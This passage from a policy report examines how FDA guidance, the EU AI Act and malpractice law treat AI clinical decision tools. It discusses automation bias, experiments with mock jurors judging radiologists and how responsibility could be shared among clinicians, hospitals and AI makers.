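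Software that gives a specific directive still fails the third criterion, and the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the device rules. The law firm Cooley goes further than the guidance when it describes such software as potentially "non-device". Because the guidance is not binding, the agency could start enforcing the rules without a new law. The National Law Review points out that the FDA also does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The change probably does little harm to safety, though, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did no better when they saw five possible diagnoses than when they saw one.

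The other change concerns automation bias and time pressure, and law firms' summaries of it conflict. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed both factors from its discussion of whether software supports a professional's decision, and concludes that more software will go unregulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth.

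The guidance supports Covington's reading. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, and discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The January 6 version still contained a reference to urgent decisions under the third criterion, which may have added to the confusion. The January 29 correction deleted leftover wording of this kind.

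The move makes little practical difference, because software that fails any one criterion remains a device. Covington also notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The examples offer some guidance. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device the FDA will regulate, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can qualify for enforcement discretion.

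The FDA states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that the agency cites only a single 2004 publication to support its concern about automation bias. In a more recent tumor-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown slightly increased experts' reliance on the AI, but automation bias occurred equally often with and without it. A simpler justification for the FDA's rule is that people need time to check advice.

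### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the maker of an AI system (the "provider") and the hospital that uses it (the "deployer"). The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires makers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

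The hospital's own duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A hospital must:

- follow the maker's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the data it feeds into the system suit the intended purpose, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities if it may pose a serious enough risk
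- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

Using a tool on a child would probably breach the first duty if the instructions restrict it to adults. Six months of logs may not be enough for the audits described earlier, because confirming a diagnosis can take longer.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

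The amendments also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems a hospital uses, not just high-risk ones. Hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU said that a strict duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones in particular. A hospital could probably meet the new duty with a course that nobody has tested. From 2028, Article 26 would set a stricter duty for high-risk tools by requiring the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence.

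Even the 2028 duties may change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027, though Orrick gives the year as 2028. The provision covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so it could reduce the maker's oversight duties while leaving the hospital's in place.

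A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go much further. It would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, after which very few of the Act's provisions would apply to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Articles 14 and 26 would no longer cover AI medical devices, although the EU's medical device law still would. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's wider proposal on medical devices. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). It is uncertain whether the exemption from the AI Act will become law, but hospitals can reasonably prepare for Article 26 anyway, since nearly everything in it is also good practice.

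### Why a duty of awareness may achieve little

Article 14 requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, but does not directly require anyone to show that users resist it. A maker might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but warnings did little in the prescribing experiment. In the Pakistan trial, even 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. The awareness duty also mentions only over-reliance, although ignoring correct advice was the more common problem in the Kenyan clinics.

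Over-reliance is also hard to prove in a single case, because the clinician might have made the same mistake without the tool. The prescribing experiment gives a sense of the difficulty. Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of cases when the software failed to flag it and in 49.1% when the software was off. If the missing alerts never prevented an error, the share of errors that they caused is

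(77.8 − 49.1) / 77.8 = 37%

In a US civil claim, the patient generally has to show that the alleged fault more likely than not caused the harm. A patient with only these figures could not show that the lack of an alert caused the prescription. Causation would be easier to prove for commission errors. Students left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with a false alert and 7.4% of cases without alerts, so by the same calculation the false alert caused 88% of the omissions in cases that had one.

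A patient suing the prescriber may not need to prove over-reliance on the tool, because prescribing a dangerous combination can be negligent whatever the reason. Proof of over-reliance matters more in a claim that the maker's display misled the prescriber. Regulators could judge the tool across many users, without having to know what happened in any one doctor's mind. If makers had to report how often clinicians keep a correct answer when the tool is wrong, regulators could compare displays.

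These weaknesses do not mean the law should stop requiring human oversight. Clinicians can notice things a tool cannot, such as a child's scan in a queue meant for adults. They can also catch some of the tool's errors, as in the 1,000-case example. Oversight also gives patients someone to question and a doctor who can stop the treatment.

The argument against a human decision-maker is strongest when the tool is much better than its users. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone was right far more often than clinicians who saw its suggestions. But the trial used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to record. Keeping a clinician in charge is much easier to justify when the clinician has information the tool lacks than when the clinician only reads the same text.

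### How mock jurors judged radiologists who disagreed with AI

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in *NEJM AI*, reports a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist (Brown University, 2025, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Bettelheim (2026) drew attention to the experiment in a November Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

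Participants received one of five versions at random. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants learned how often the AI made errors.

| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often it misses bleeds | about 33% |
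| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed that the radiologist missed than when there was no AI, a difference Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient differed by six points from the share with no AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, so agreeing with a wrong tool may give a radiologist little protection.

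The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who have the condition. Jurors who learned it may have understood that even a good tool misses some bleeds. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital that measures its tool's local error rates could therefore have useful evidence in court.

The participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Many disputes also never reach a jury. The experiment covered only missed abnormalities, so it does not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who believed a false mark and ordered a harmful procedure.

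### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice. Courts usually compare a doctor's decision with standard care, so following unusual advice looked risky. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

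The study's participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis included 2,808 people recruited in 2023 and 2024.

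| Dose the patient received | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Participants from the US public rated either dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI recommended it, and rated the standard dose 0.29 points more reasonable than a nonstandard one. A physician who rejected a recommendation for the standard dose gained neither increase and received the lowest rating. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the physician could either follow the AI or give the standard dose, and participants judged the two choices about equally reasonable.

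Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using medical AI. The results support this conclusion when the AI gives unusual advice, but also suggest that a physician needs good reasons to overrule an AI that recommends standard care. However, the differences were small, and even the lowest average was above the scale's midpoint. The experiment used only one case, which concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. The participants were 248 German physicians at academic hospitals, who may not resemble court-appointed experts.

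### How liability can encourage deference

A doctor's legal risk depends on more than a jury's opinion:

risk of losing a lawsuit = chance of harm × chance of a claim after harm × chance of losing the claim

Suppose every harmed patient sues, and doctors lose 70% of claims after rejecting AI advice and 50% after following it. If following the advice would harm 10 in 1,000 patients and rejecting it would harm 8, rejecting it is better for patients. But the doctor would lose 5.6 claims per 1,000 patients by rejecting it and 5 by following it. With these invented figures, doctors lose fewer claims by following the advice unless rejecting it reduces harm by at least 29%.

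Doctors may also respond by ordering more tests. Bernstein told Axios that he worried about this "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. In the earlier general screening example, a radiologist who ordered another scan after every flag to avoid a lawsuit would scan 99 people without the disease to confirm nine cases.

Written records may strengthen the pressure. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find a mark that the radiologist dismissed. A hospital should still keep these records, because it cannot investigate errors without them. It could ask radiologists to briefly record why they dismissed an important mark, to give a court something to weigh against the AI's finding. Nobody has shown that this changes verdicts, and recording a reason for every false mark would take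 too long. The experiments measured how people judge doctors, so the effect on doctors' own decisions is a plausible inference.

### Sharing responsibility

Patients may be able to seek compensation through malpractice, vicarious liability or product liability claims, according to an editorial by the radiologist Jonathan Mezrich described in Health Imaging. Malpractice claims concern the clinician's care, vicarious liability makes an employer answer for its staff, and product liability concerns a defective product.

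The anticoagulant case from the start of this report could involve all three. If the ECG software mislabeled a clear tracing from a patient it was designed for, the patient might have a claim against the maker. If the clinic had used the software on patients with pacemakers against the instructions, the clinic would be harder to defend. If the doctor prescribed the drug without looking at the tracing, the patient could sue the doctor and perhaps the doctor's employer. If several of these failures occurred together, a court would have to decide how much each contributed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, warns that this is difficult when nobody can explain how the AI reached its output.

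For now, clinicians seem likely to bear much of the blame. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* explains that physicians generally remain responsible for the final decision. It finds little precedent for holding the organizations behind LLMs liable, partly because many LLMs carry disclaimers or tell users to consult a professional. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a European survey of radiologists described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

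In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for US laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A shield would reduce the pressure to defer to AI tools, and it is fair to doctors who could not have detected a tool's error. But a shield that covered every use of AI would also protect a doctor who accepted a false label without reading the tracing. A narrower law could protect only clinicians who used the tool for its intended purpose and reasonably checked its output.

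Makers are best placed to correct a model, and hospitals choose where to use it and how much time staff have to check it. Holding only the clinician responsible would give makers and hospitals little legal reason to prevent errors. Until courts or legislators settle how liability is divided, a hospital can address part of the problem in the purchase contract by requiring the maker to disclose error rates, report software changes, supply logs after an incident and carry insurance.
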